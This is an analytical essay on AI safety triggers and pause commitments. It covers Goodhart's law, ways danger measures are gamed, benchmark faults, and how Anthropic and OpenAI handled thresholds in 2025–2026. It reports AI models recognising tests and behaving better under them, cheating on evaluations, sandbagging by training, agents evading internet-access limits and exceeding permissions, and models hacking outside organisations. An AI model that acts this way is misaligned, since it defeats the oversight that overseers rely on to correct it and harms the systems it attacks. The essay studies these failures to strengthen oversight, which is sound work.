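A company can bring back a withdrawn model if it has kept the weights. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models long term and hopes eventually to make past models available to the public again. It acknowledges that retirement takes models away from users who value them and from researchers who want to compare them with later ones. It also thinks retirement may create risks to safety and model welfare.

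For the last of these reasons, Anthropic interviews models before it retires them and records any preferences they express. It first tried this with Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's answers were generally neutral about its retirement but included requests for a standard interview process and more help for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page for those users.

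Preserving a model also reduces what a company loses by acting on a weak warning. Suppose leaving a dangerous model in use would cause a loss of 60 units, and permanently retiring a safe one would cause a loss of 20. Withdrawal is then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 25 percent (20 ÷ 80). If the company can bring a safe model back after a short suspension, a mistake might lose it only 5 units, and withdrawal becomes worthwhile at about 8 percent (5 ÷ 65). The company can therefore set a lower threshold. An airline would lose more by doing the same with a disc, because it has to scrap the discs it withdraws.

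A company that keeps a retired model's weights still has to protect them from theft. If the hazard comes from someone possessing the model, the company can remove that hazard only by permanently deleting every copy. Keeping the weights also makes it easier to override the decision to retire the model. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days of removing it, which did no obvious harm because the removal was meant to simplify its products. If a company withdrew a model as dangerous, it would need a condition for restoring the model as strict as the one for resuming training, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's retirement schedule has one.

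## How the measured number is gamed

Once a measured number decides whether a company may train, release or restore a model, everyone with a stake in the decision has a reason to influence the number. In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar problem in monetary policy, where statistical patterns tended to break down once officials used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts how the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave this idea, now called Goodhart's law, its familiar form: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

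### Four ways a measure fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that usually go under the one name.

Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary measurement error, because choosing the best score partly selects for favorable errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Suppose a company may release an AI model only if it scores below 45 on a test of dangerous skills. The company trains five versions, all with a true score of 50, and the test's errors have a standard deviation of 5. Each version has a 16 percent chance of scoring below 45, but there is a 58 percent chance that at least one will. The company can release that version in good faith, although it is as dangerous as the others. Requiring the chosen version to pass a second test would cut the chance of this mistake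 to about 9 percent.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when the number moves outside the range where anyone has checked it. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows. A time-horizon trigger has the same weakness above 16 hours, the limit of METR's reliable measurements.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measured number in a way that doesn't affect the hazard. For example, a teacher can alter grades without the students learning any more. Suppose safer models tend to attach more warnings to their answers, so a company makes frequent warnings a condition of release. Training a model to add warnings would satisfy the condition, but its advice could be as dangerous as before.

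Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone exploits a measure set by a person with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant recall the story, which may be a legend, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. A company would create a similar incentive if it paid its testers a bonus for every launch, because they could earn the bonus by stopping their tests before they found out what the model can do.

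In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of this pressure depends on the "tail" of the gap between the measure and the true goal, meaning how common very large gaps are. In some cases, pushing the measure further just stops helping. In others, where large gaps are common enough, it does damage, so a company that searched hard for models with low danger scores could end up with more dangerous models than if it had searched less.

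The defence also depends on who is distorting the number. A company may distort it to avoid a halt, a model may behave well only in tests, and the people who write a test may skew the result by mistake.

### Staying just under the line

French labour law provides a well-measured case of companies avoiding a threshold. A firm with 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff, and send the government monthly details of its employment contracts. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records for French firms from 1995 to 2007. In 2000, far fewer manufacturers had 50 employees than had 49. About 12 percent of firms with 49 employees had the same number a year later, compared with 4 percent of firms with 47 and 2 percent of firms with 52. Firms cluster between about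 46 and 49 employees, and are unusually scarce from 50 to about 59. American firms show no such pattern at 50.

Garicano and colleagues estimate that the rules cost a firm above the threshold about as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour. They put the loss to France at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. Firms just below the threshold were more productive than their size would suggest, because some would have grown without the rules. Similarly, a model just below a compute threshold might be more capable than its compute suggests if its developer put the extra effort into other improvements.

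The drop at 50 employees is less clear in payroll records than in tax records. Some firms may therefore have reported 49 employees while employing more, though the two sets of records also count workers differently.

There is no good evidence that AI developers cluster below compute thresholds in the same way, and many have exceeded them. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated that about 30 public models were above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in April 2025, and two were above 10²⁶. They expected between 103 and 306 models to be above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI lists Yi Lightning and Llama-3 70B as just under that threshold, but does not suggest that their developers were avoiding it.

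Clustering could go unnoticed because outsiders have to estimate the training compute of many models. When Garicano and colleagues added random errors to firm sizes in their theoretical model, typically by a factor of 1.6 in either direction, the break at 50 employees became almost impossible to see. Errors that large in compute estimates would also hide a cluster, especially with only a few dozen models.

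AI developers also have less need to hold back than French firms do. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes ways to get a very capable model without crossing a compute threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or using more computing for each answer. Neither the EU's threshold nor the former American one counts the computing used for answers.

A regulator with accurate figures could check whether models cluster just below a threshold. If ten models fall close to it, about half should be on each side, and chance alone would put nine or more below it only about 1 percent of the time. To get those figures, the regulator would need to see training records, which companies treat as trade secrets. It could also weaken the incentive to stay below the threshold by adding duties in small steps instead of all at once, though this would make the rule more complicated.

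### Weak tests and leaked answers

A company can lower a model's danger score by testing it less thoroughly. Suppose a model completes one step of a cyberattack in 10 percent of attempts. If the test allows one attempt, the score is 10 percent, but if it allows ten and counts any success, the score is about 65 percent. A trigger set at 50 percent would fire only on the second test, even though a real attacker could keep trying.

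The rule should therefore fix how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use and how much computing power is available to it. Otherwise a company can weaken the test and present the change as a saving, since ten attempts cost ten times as much as one. Fixed procedures also go out of date, which is a reason to let outside testers try harder than the rule requires. If they get a much higher score than the company did, the company's test was too weak. A score that is still rising when testing stops is another warning sign. A model that improves from 40 to 48 percent between its fifth and tenth attempts would probably score higher with a hundred.

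Training a model on the test questions usually raises its score. This would set off a false alarm on a test of dangerous skills, which few companies would want, but it produces a false pass on a test of good behaviour. A company could train its model to refuse every dangerous question in a published test, and the model might still answer the same questions when they are reworded. If the restart condition used that test, work could resume with the hazard unchanged. A company could also train a model to fail the known questions on a test of dangerous skills without removing the skills.

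The usual defence is a held-out test, whose questions the developer never sees. Testers compare the model's score on these questions with its score on public questions of the same difficulty. If a model gets about 70 percent right and each set has 200 questions, a gap of 9 points or more would occur by chance only about one time in 20. A model that scored 90 percent on the public set and 70 percent on the private one would almost certainly have had help on the public questions.

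Held-out tests are expensive because experts have to write new questions, and each use risks leaking them. Keeping the questions secret also means fewer people can check them for mistakes.

Testers who can see the training records can look for the cause of such a gap by searching the data for the test questions, or for examples that teach the model to fail them. Companies will want to limit what those testers publish, as Anthropic did with METR's report, so the public may have to take the testers' conclusions on trust.

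### Models that recognise a test

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with software that detected emissions tests. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test, so the cars passed, and made the controls less effective in normal driving. Some of the cars then emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard.

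Repeating the laboratory test would only have produced more passes. The fraud came to light because West Virginia University researchers, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, raised questions in 2014 about what the cars emitted on the road, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The EPA publicly accused Volkswagen in September 2015 and announced a week later that its future checks would screen for such software. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three criminal charges and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, or about $7,300 a car, not counting its other settlements.

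Volkswagen deliberately installed software that recognised emissions tests, but a language model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) described the models in its experiments as too weak to actively manipulate a measure, but called it entirely plausible that later models could do so. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that signs of test awareness had risen from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during one experimental training run.

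This was a single run, and a model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently in it. If it always behaves well when it recognises one, the reading falls as follows:

measured rate of misbehaviour = true rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of real tasks, and the trigger fires at 4 percent:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Measured rate | Does the trigger fire? |
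|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.90% | Yes |
| 20.6% | 3.97% | No |
| 90% | 0.50% | No |

The model behaves equally badly in all three rows. Testers could correct the measurement if they knew how many tests the model had recognised as tests, but they can count only the cases where it leaves some sign of having done so. Recognising tests has the opposite effect to the cheating METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol, which could make that model look more capable than it was.

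One defence is to build tests from real tasks, which give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. Another is to check a random sample of what the model does in use, as road tests do for car exhaust. If the model misbehaves in 5 percent of tasks, a sample of 100 has a 99 percent chance of containing at least one case. If its test results are almost spotless, the difference indicates that it behaves better when tested.

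Spot checks intrude on customers' privacy and detect misbehaviour only after it has happened. They are also much less useful against rare disasters, since reviewers would have to check millions of tasks to find a fault that occurs once in a million. Companies can reduce both the intrusion and the harm by first checking the work their own staff give the model, before releasing it to customers.

### Faulty tests

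The people who write a test can distort its scores even when they have no stake in the result. SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies widely used to compare their models, is a set of 500 real software problems. The model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, then automatic checks it can't see test whether the fix works. OpenAI tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, so a mistake in such a test can affect safety decisions.

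OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the problems, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent, or about 82 problems:

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Checks accept only one way of writing the solution | 35.5% | The fix must contain a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions |
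| Checks cover work the description leaves out | 18.8% | The description gives one fault, but the checks cover three |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

The 59.4 percent applies only to problems that OpenAI chose because a model kept failing them. If the 82 problems are impossible to solve honestly and all the others are sound, the highest honest score is 418 out of 500, or about 84 percent. A company that promised to stop at 85 percent would then never have to stop, however good its model became. A trigger set at 80 percent would fire only once the model could solve 96 percent of the sound problems.

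Leaked answers, by contrast, raised the score. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score. The best score had risen by slightly less than that over the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. A trigger based on this test could therefore have fired too early if a model had seen the answers, and too late otherwise.

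The impossible problems turned out to be a good way to detect leaks, so a test-maker could plant a few. A model that gets them right must have seen the answers or found a way to cheat. Planting them has little downside if they don't count towards the score.

The Decoder suggested that OpenAI might have a strategic reason to criticise SWE-bench Verified, since leaked answers can make rivals' models look better. But OpenAI had helped to create the test, and it found the problem in its own model too.

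OpenAI then recommended a different test, SWE-bench Pro. In eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent, according to OpenAI. The company then reviewed those tasks too, found faults in roughly 30 percent and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' past changes. If all the faulty tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 70 percent without cheating, so either many of them were still solvable or models were passing them in some other way.

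A company could have written either test into a trigger in good faith and found its threshold meaningless within a year or two. Before adopting a test, it should have experts attempt the problems and check the scoring. This is slow work. OpenAI's audit took at least 828 reviews, and building the original set of 500 took about 5,100. The trigger should also say what happens if the test later proves unreliable. The safest provision bars the company from moving on to a more capable model until an outside tester has approved a replacement test and set its threshold, which gives the company a reason to find one quickly.

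A second, different measure helps show when the first has gone wrong. OpenAI investigated SWE-bench Verified after progress on it slowed, to find out whether the models or the test were responsible. If scores on a coding test hardly change while models' time horizons double, someone should examine the test. The company has to pay for both measures, and it will sometimes investigate a difference that reflects the models' actual abilities rather than a faulty test.

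### Numbers compared with written arguments

A company could promise to publish a written argument that its model is safe, and let readers judge it, instead of setting a numerical limit. The AI Futures Project's researchers preferred a perplexity limit, even one that can be gamed, because it is at least a concrete number.

The Volkswagen case supports using a measured number even though it can be gamed. The company gamed its number for years, but the nitrogen oxide standard was public and anyone with the right equipment could test a car against it. Once outsiders did, Volkswagen had little room to argue about what the result meant. If the law had required only a convincing explanation of why the cars were clean enough, Volkswagen could have responded to the road measurements by revising its explanation. Gaming a number also usually requires someone to do something, such as write software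 or alter training data, which leaves records that an investigator can find, whereas leaving a doubt out of a written argument leaves no record.

A written argument also offers little protection against gamed tests, because its evidence usually includes the same test results. If a model recognises its tests, both the number and the argument will be wrong.

But a written argument can cover things that nobody thought to measure. When some of OpenAI's testers felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off, no number in the release process captured this. A fixed number can also stop being useful, as 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified would have, and a company could keep citing it as proof of safety. With a written argument, critics can at least object that the test no longer works.

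A measured number is therefore the right basis for deciding when a company must stop, provided that outsiders can repeat the measurement. A written argument or staff judgement can justify stopping when the number looks fine, but not continuing once it has crossed the threshold. Otherwise staff could avoid a halt by writing a better argument instead of gaming the number.

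## What AI companies did when their triggers came due

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had models that reached one of their own published danger levels, or came close enough to start an argument. Both companies also stopped some of their work in 2026, in some cases for weeks. These stops and danger levels coincided only once:

| Case | Had the model passed a published level? | What stopped | For how long | Who chose the restart | Did the rule change first? |
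|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic couldn't rule it out | Nothing; Anthropic added safeguards and released it | – | – | Yes, eight days before |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | OpenAI treated it as if it had | Nothing | – | – | No, but OpenAI called the wording ambiguous |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | No, in Anthropic's judgement | Nothing | – | – | No, but Anthropic rewrote it two weeks after publishing that judgement |
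| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Not ruled out at first, later confirmed | Some internal work and training | About two to three weeks | OpenAI | OpenAI was planning a rewrite |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI cited none | The release | No end date | OpenAI | – |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Anthropic said no; outsiders doubted it | Nothing | – | – | Anthropic had clarified it in April |
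| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Anthropic cited none | The start of pretraining | At least six weeks | Anthropic | – |

The last column matters because a company can avoid a stop by changing the rule before it applies.

### Anthropic's revisions up to May 2025

Anthropic's public log of changes to its policy covers eight versions up to May 2026. It contains no mention of a pause under the company's 2023 promise to stop training if protections were not ready.

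The log does include a frank review of the first year, published in October 2024. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Some tests had left out basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, the company had not designed its tests to establish the policy's safety margin, a factor of six in the scale of training. Anthropic judged that the lapses had created minimal risk and concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and better tracking.

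Anthropic then extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed tests. The aim was reasonable, but the extension was far longer than the three days it had missed. At METR's older doubling time of seven months, a model's time horizon grows by 35 percent in three months and 81 percent in six, so a company that doubled its interval from three months to six would have to lower its threshold by about a quarter to keep the same protection.

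Some later revisions added to the rules. Version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately well-funded states develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the thresholds for AI research into two levels.

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called ASL-3. It loosened the ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to prevent theft of the model's weights. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it covered. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as any insider working for a state.

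Anthropic called this a minor revision. It made the required protection easier to achieve without changing the level at which a model counts as dangerous, but either kind of change can let a model go on sale. Skilled employees are among the people best placed to copy the weights. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have failed the earlier standard. If it had failed, it would have had to protect Opus 4 another way or hold it back.

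Readers could easily miss such changes. Obsolete found that the main version history did not flag the dropped promise to define ASL-4, although a marked-up PDF linked from the same page discussed it. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated".

Even so, the rule seems to have led to better safeguards. Anthropic says the rule made it develop increasingly accurate filters for dangerous chemical and biological questions, which it needed to meet ASL-3. The trigger in the payoff example at the start worked the same way. But this is Anthropic's own account, and the company might have built the filters anyway.

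### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Two weeks earlier, it had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to say with confidence.

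Anthropic said its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. The results of a large laboratory trial it supported were still ambiguous, especially because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic could add safeguards to its own models on evidence like this, but it had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, and the evidence was too unclear for that.

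Anthropic also doubted that it could meet its higher standards alone. RAND, a research institute, had described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and said it would likely require help from national security agencies. A company that promises to pause until it has such security may have to pause indefinitely while its rivals continue. Anthropic thought that defining the higher levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them would defeat the purpose of the policy, and preferred to admit the problem before it reached those levels.

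Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, had laid the basis for this argument in his 2024 primer. He made an exception for companies facing a less careful rival and hoped that regulators would take over. By February 2026, Anthropic believed that talk of AI safety had yet to gain meaningful traction in the US federal government. Without regulation, a company in a close race could already have used Karnofsky's exception, so dropping the pause removed a promise that such a company would probably never have had to keep.

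How much a company achieves by stopping alone depends on how its rivals react. Imagine four companies building advanced AI. Three have a 5 percent chance each of causing a catastrophe, and a more careful one has a 2 percent chance. If the risks are independent, these are the results:

| What the careful company does | Risk from each rival | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Continues | 5% | 16.0% |
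| Stops, and its rivals don't react | 5% | 14.3% |
| Stops, and its rivals become less careful | 6% | 16.9% |
| Stops, and its rivals slow down | 4% | 11.5% |

Amodei believes that a careful company makes its rivals safer by leading the field. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. But he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. thezvi considers this a poor trade because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate. Nobody has measured either effect well, so people who disagree about version 3.0 may be disagreeing about whether 4 or 6 percent is the better guess.

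Critics also complained that Anthropic had let people believe the pause was binding. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, published an essay called *RSPs Are Pauses Done Right*. People acted on that understanding. METR had offered the idea as a compromise to those who wanted a moratorium, and Amodei writes that many recruits joined because of Anthropic's reputation for one responsible practice or another. If the pause influenced them, Anthropic benefited from the promise in 2023 and withdrew it when keeping it might have become expensive. Kydland and Prescott's model predicts this behavior when nothing prevents the decision-maker from changing the plan.

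Anthropic never promised to leave the policy unchanged, so changing it didn't break the company's own rules. The 2023 version allowed the board to amend it, and the company says it always planned the policy as a "living document". It also published the new version with its reasons, rather than keeping the old wording and interpreting it loosely. But none of this helps people who relied on the promise to pause, who now have reason to expect that the company could withdraw its other promises too.

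Version 3.0 replaced hard commitments with a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", a set of public goals against which Anthropic grades itself. One goal was to launch ambitious research projects on information security. On 2 April Anthropic announced that it had launched them and counted the goal as achieved. Outsiders can check that kind of goal fairly easily, but a project launch doesn't show that the model weights have become harder to steal.

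Version 3.1, published the same day, made clear that Anthropic was still free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It also specified that "doubling" in the threshold for AI research meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. The earlier wording could have been read as doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic said this did not significantly change the policy, but under the productivity reading, the staff estimates of a twelvefold gain would have fired the trigger by November if they were trusted. Under the definition Anthropic chose, METR's estimate of 1.9 times let the company argue that the trigger had not fired.

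### OpenAI's two levels and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework had two danger levels. At the High level, OpenAI had to put adequate safeguards in place before releasing a model. At the Critical level, it also needed safeguards during development, and it promised to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards.

Under the framework, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall danger. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer. The public acknowledgement is valuable because outsiders would at least know about the override. But the promise to remain more protective would be easy to keep if the other developer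 had hardly any safeguards.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having High capability in cybersecurity at launch, which it did as a precaution. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards against deceptive behavior or sabotage by the model itself, which OpenAI's framework required at that level. California requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so the group argued that OpenAI had broken the law.

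OpenAI answered that it needed these safeguards only for a model that had High cyber ability and could also work independently over long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex could not work independently for that long. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said it was confident it had complied with the law.

The dispute is over whether the rule had one condition or two. A rule that requires two conditions misses more of the dangerous models, as in the earlier example of combining measures. OpenAI's reading may well be what its staff meant when they wrote the framework. But the company didn't publicly choose a reading until it had a finished model to sell, and it chose the one that allowed the launch. An outside body with the power to interpret the wording could have settled the question before February.

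### Astra

Of all these cases, GPT-6 Astra comes closest to a trigger that fired and stopped something. OpenAI had described the Critical level more than a year earlier. It also applied the cautious standard of proof. These were the main steps:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and paused internal Astra work that fell short of stricter controls |
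| 18 August | Announced that it had paused reinforcement learning intended for deployment for two weeks, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Started the largest run |
| 1 September | Declared Astra its first model at the Critical level |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra to selected customers |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) covers both the pauses and the declaration that the model was Critical. OpenAI released Astra two days after that declaration, but it had been taking precautions since the first warning on 7 August, 27 days before the release. The short gap therefore doesn't show that the trigger failed. OpenAI also gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber abilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The company had never promised to withhold a Critical model permanently, only to put safeguards in place, and it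 decided for itself that those safeguards were good enough.

The order of events is harder to defend. OpenAI started its largest run four days before it announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. If it had already specified the safeguards for that level, the run was within the rules. But, as described earlier, it had not published a test for lifting the hold, so outsiders had no standard to judge the decision by. Meanwhile, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was preparing to change the rules.

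The trigger also may not have caused the pauses. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which would have given OpenAI good reason to pause some work even without a framework.

Astra's history raises the question of whether a company must have safeguards ready before a model reaches a danger level. Under a retroactive if-then commitment, the company could instead continue past that level, then add the safeguards or withdraw the model once the danger is clear. This suits the problem Anthropic described, because nobody has to stop for an ambiguous test. Developers can also quickly withdraw a model that runs on their own computers. OpenAI, for example, replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day.

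However, a retroactive rule leaves the public unprotected while the company builds the safeguards. If that takes three months and the time horizon doubles every four months, the most capable model's time horizon will be 68 percent past the trigger level by the time they are ready. Some harms also can't be undone. A developer can't recall stolen weights, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during testing, when there was no product to withdraw. A retroactive rule is reasonable for mistakes that the company can notice and reverse, such as flattery, but not for cyberattacks or theft.

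### Stops after incidents

Later in September, OpenAI halted work on its models twice more without citing a danger level. It paused training of its latest models after agents got round limits on their internet access. It would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. On 28 September, it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, KTVU reported. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it had permission to do.

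OpenAI sacrificed more in this stop than in any of its others, because it gave up a planned product launch. The decision also shows that staff concerns can still stop a release at a company under heavy competition, although some testers' unease about GPT-4o did not stop one in 2025. But OpenAI didn't publish how often the model exceeded its permissions, or how rare this would have to become before a release.

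After reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. It then halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

If each organisation was hacked in a single run, those figures amount to about one breach in every 47,000 runs. At that rate, a model would have a 94 percent chance of completing 3,000 test runs without a breach, and so meeting the condition in the model clause above. Many of the 141,000 runs may have given Claude no way to reach the internet, in which case the rate in realistic conditions was higher. Even so, a company that runs hundreds of thousands of tests needs a much stricter restart condition than 3,000 clean runs.

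### Anthropic's delay after its stock-market listing

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Wang and Soni (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that Anthropic released a new version of Claude Opus ten days later. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had to tell investors what might reduce its profits.

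Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models was inherent to staying at the frontier. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, the company said that models less than six months old had brought in more than 80 percent of the last quarter's revenue, and warned that its safety measures might slow it relative to competitors without similar constraints. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also acknowledged that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

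In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not limit the pace of frontier AI development on its own, apart from letting in outside evaluators.

A month later Anthropic did delay a model on its own. Its shares began trading on 19 November, after a record offering that raised $81 billion. On 30 November, Amodei announced that pretraining of the next model would begin in January instead of November. He said that the decision was not prompted by a safety or security incident, or by a credible concern about one, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company was moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects and setting up restricted computing clusters to make the weights harder to steal.

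Press reports differ on what Anthropic paused. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes only a delay in training. Scripps News adds that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, although it also says the company had kept releasing models in recent months. Outsiders can check a pause in releases more easily than a delay in training, because they can't see when a training run was due to start.

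Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. He estimated that Chinese models are 6 to 12 months behind, so the delay is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Epoch AI estimates that freely downloadable models trail closed ones by about four months, and six weeks is about a third of that gap.

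A delay also costs money. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. If 80 percent of that came from models under six months old, new models earned about $1 billion a week. Anthropic would not lose all of this during a six-week delay, since customers could keep using the current models, and most of the loss would come after the new model's planned release date. But it has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it has to pay whether or not it is training a model.

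Shareholders had little formal power to prevent the delay. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a special share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to weigh its public purpose against its investors' financial interests. Investors could still sell their shares and make it harder for the company to raise money.

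*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. The rise added about $90 billion to the value of a company worth roughly $1.3 trillion. This doesn't show that investors reward caution, because Anthropic's value had fallen 35 percent in less than two weeks, from $2 trillion on its first day of trading, and a 7 percent move was not unusual. Nolan also reports weekend rumours, which Anthropic had not confirmed, that it had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and some investors may have bought for that reason. At most, the rise suggests that a short delay need not frighten shareholders, though a stop with no end date might.

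The timing fits more than one explanation. Anthropic announced the delay after it had raised its money, when a bad reaction from investors would do less harm than a month earlier. METR had also found on 5 November that the company's progress had nearly doubled in speed, and safety campaigners had protested outside its offices on the day of the listing. Amodei named none of these as a trigger.

Because the delay was proactive, Anthropic remains free to decide differently next time. If it had announced that its AI research threshold had been reached, people could have asked for the same response whenever METR measured a similar pace. A proactive delay also lets the company act on weaker evidence, without first settling what "doubling" means, which is an advantage when the hazard is this hard to measure.

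At the start of December, it was too early in the delay to tell whether a rival would use it to get ahead. Competition was already close, with Moonshot, a Chinese company, selling Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

### Fired triggers and chosen stops

In three of these cases, those of Claude Opus 4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra, a company said that its model had reached a published level or could not rule it out. The companies released all three models, and the longest wait after a warning was 27 days, for Astra. No published level required the two stops that were longer or had no end date, those of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's next model.

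The number of stops can't show whether triggers are useless. A company rarely has to stop if its trigger works as it should, because it builds its safeguards in time, but it also rarely stops if it doesn't intend to honour the trigger. Three cases would also be too few to settle the question. Even if they were independent, they would be consistent with a trigger causing a long stop up to 63 percent of the time.

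A trigger is tested when a model reaches the set level before its safeguards are ready. Astra is the best candidate for such a case. OpenAI stopped some of its work, which supports having the rule, but the support is weaker because the Hugging Face attack had given the company another reason to stop three weeks earlier.

Companies may have kept other cases to themselves. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini hacked into three companies in May 2026, and that Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. A company that can keep a breach quiet for four months could probably also hide a test result near a threshold.

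In all seven cases, the company took the measurement or made the final judgment on it, and whenever it stopped, it also chose when to restart. Outsiders made that decision only when the US government suspended Claude Fable 5 in June, and the government had not published a level either. Nobody has yet tested a trigger with a level fixed in advance and someone other than the developer deciding whether the model has passed it.

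## Making a trigger withstand commercial pressure

Nuclear power, mining and banking have all had rules that let an outsider stop a company. Each has also had a case where the stop came too late or not at all, and official investigators found a different fault each time.

### The Davis-Besse reactor

In early 2001, engineers at the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in the nozzles, the metal tubes that carry control rods through a reactor's lid. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) didn't know which other reactors had such cracks, so it judged the risk by how many more years each reactor would have to run before heat had aged its nozzles as much as Oconee's. In August it asked the owners of reactors within five years of that point to inspect the nozzles by 31 December.

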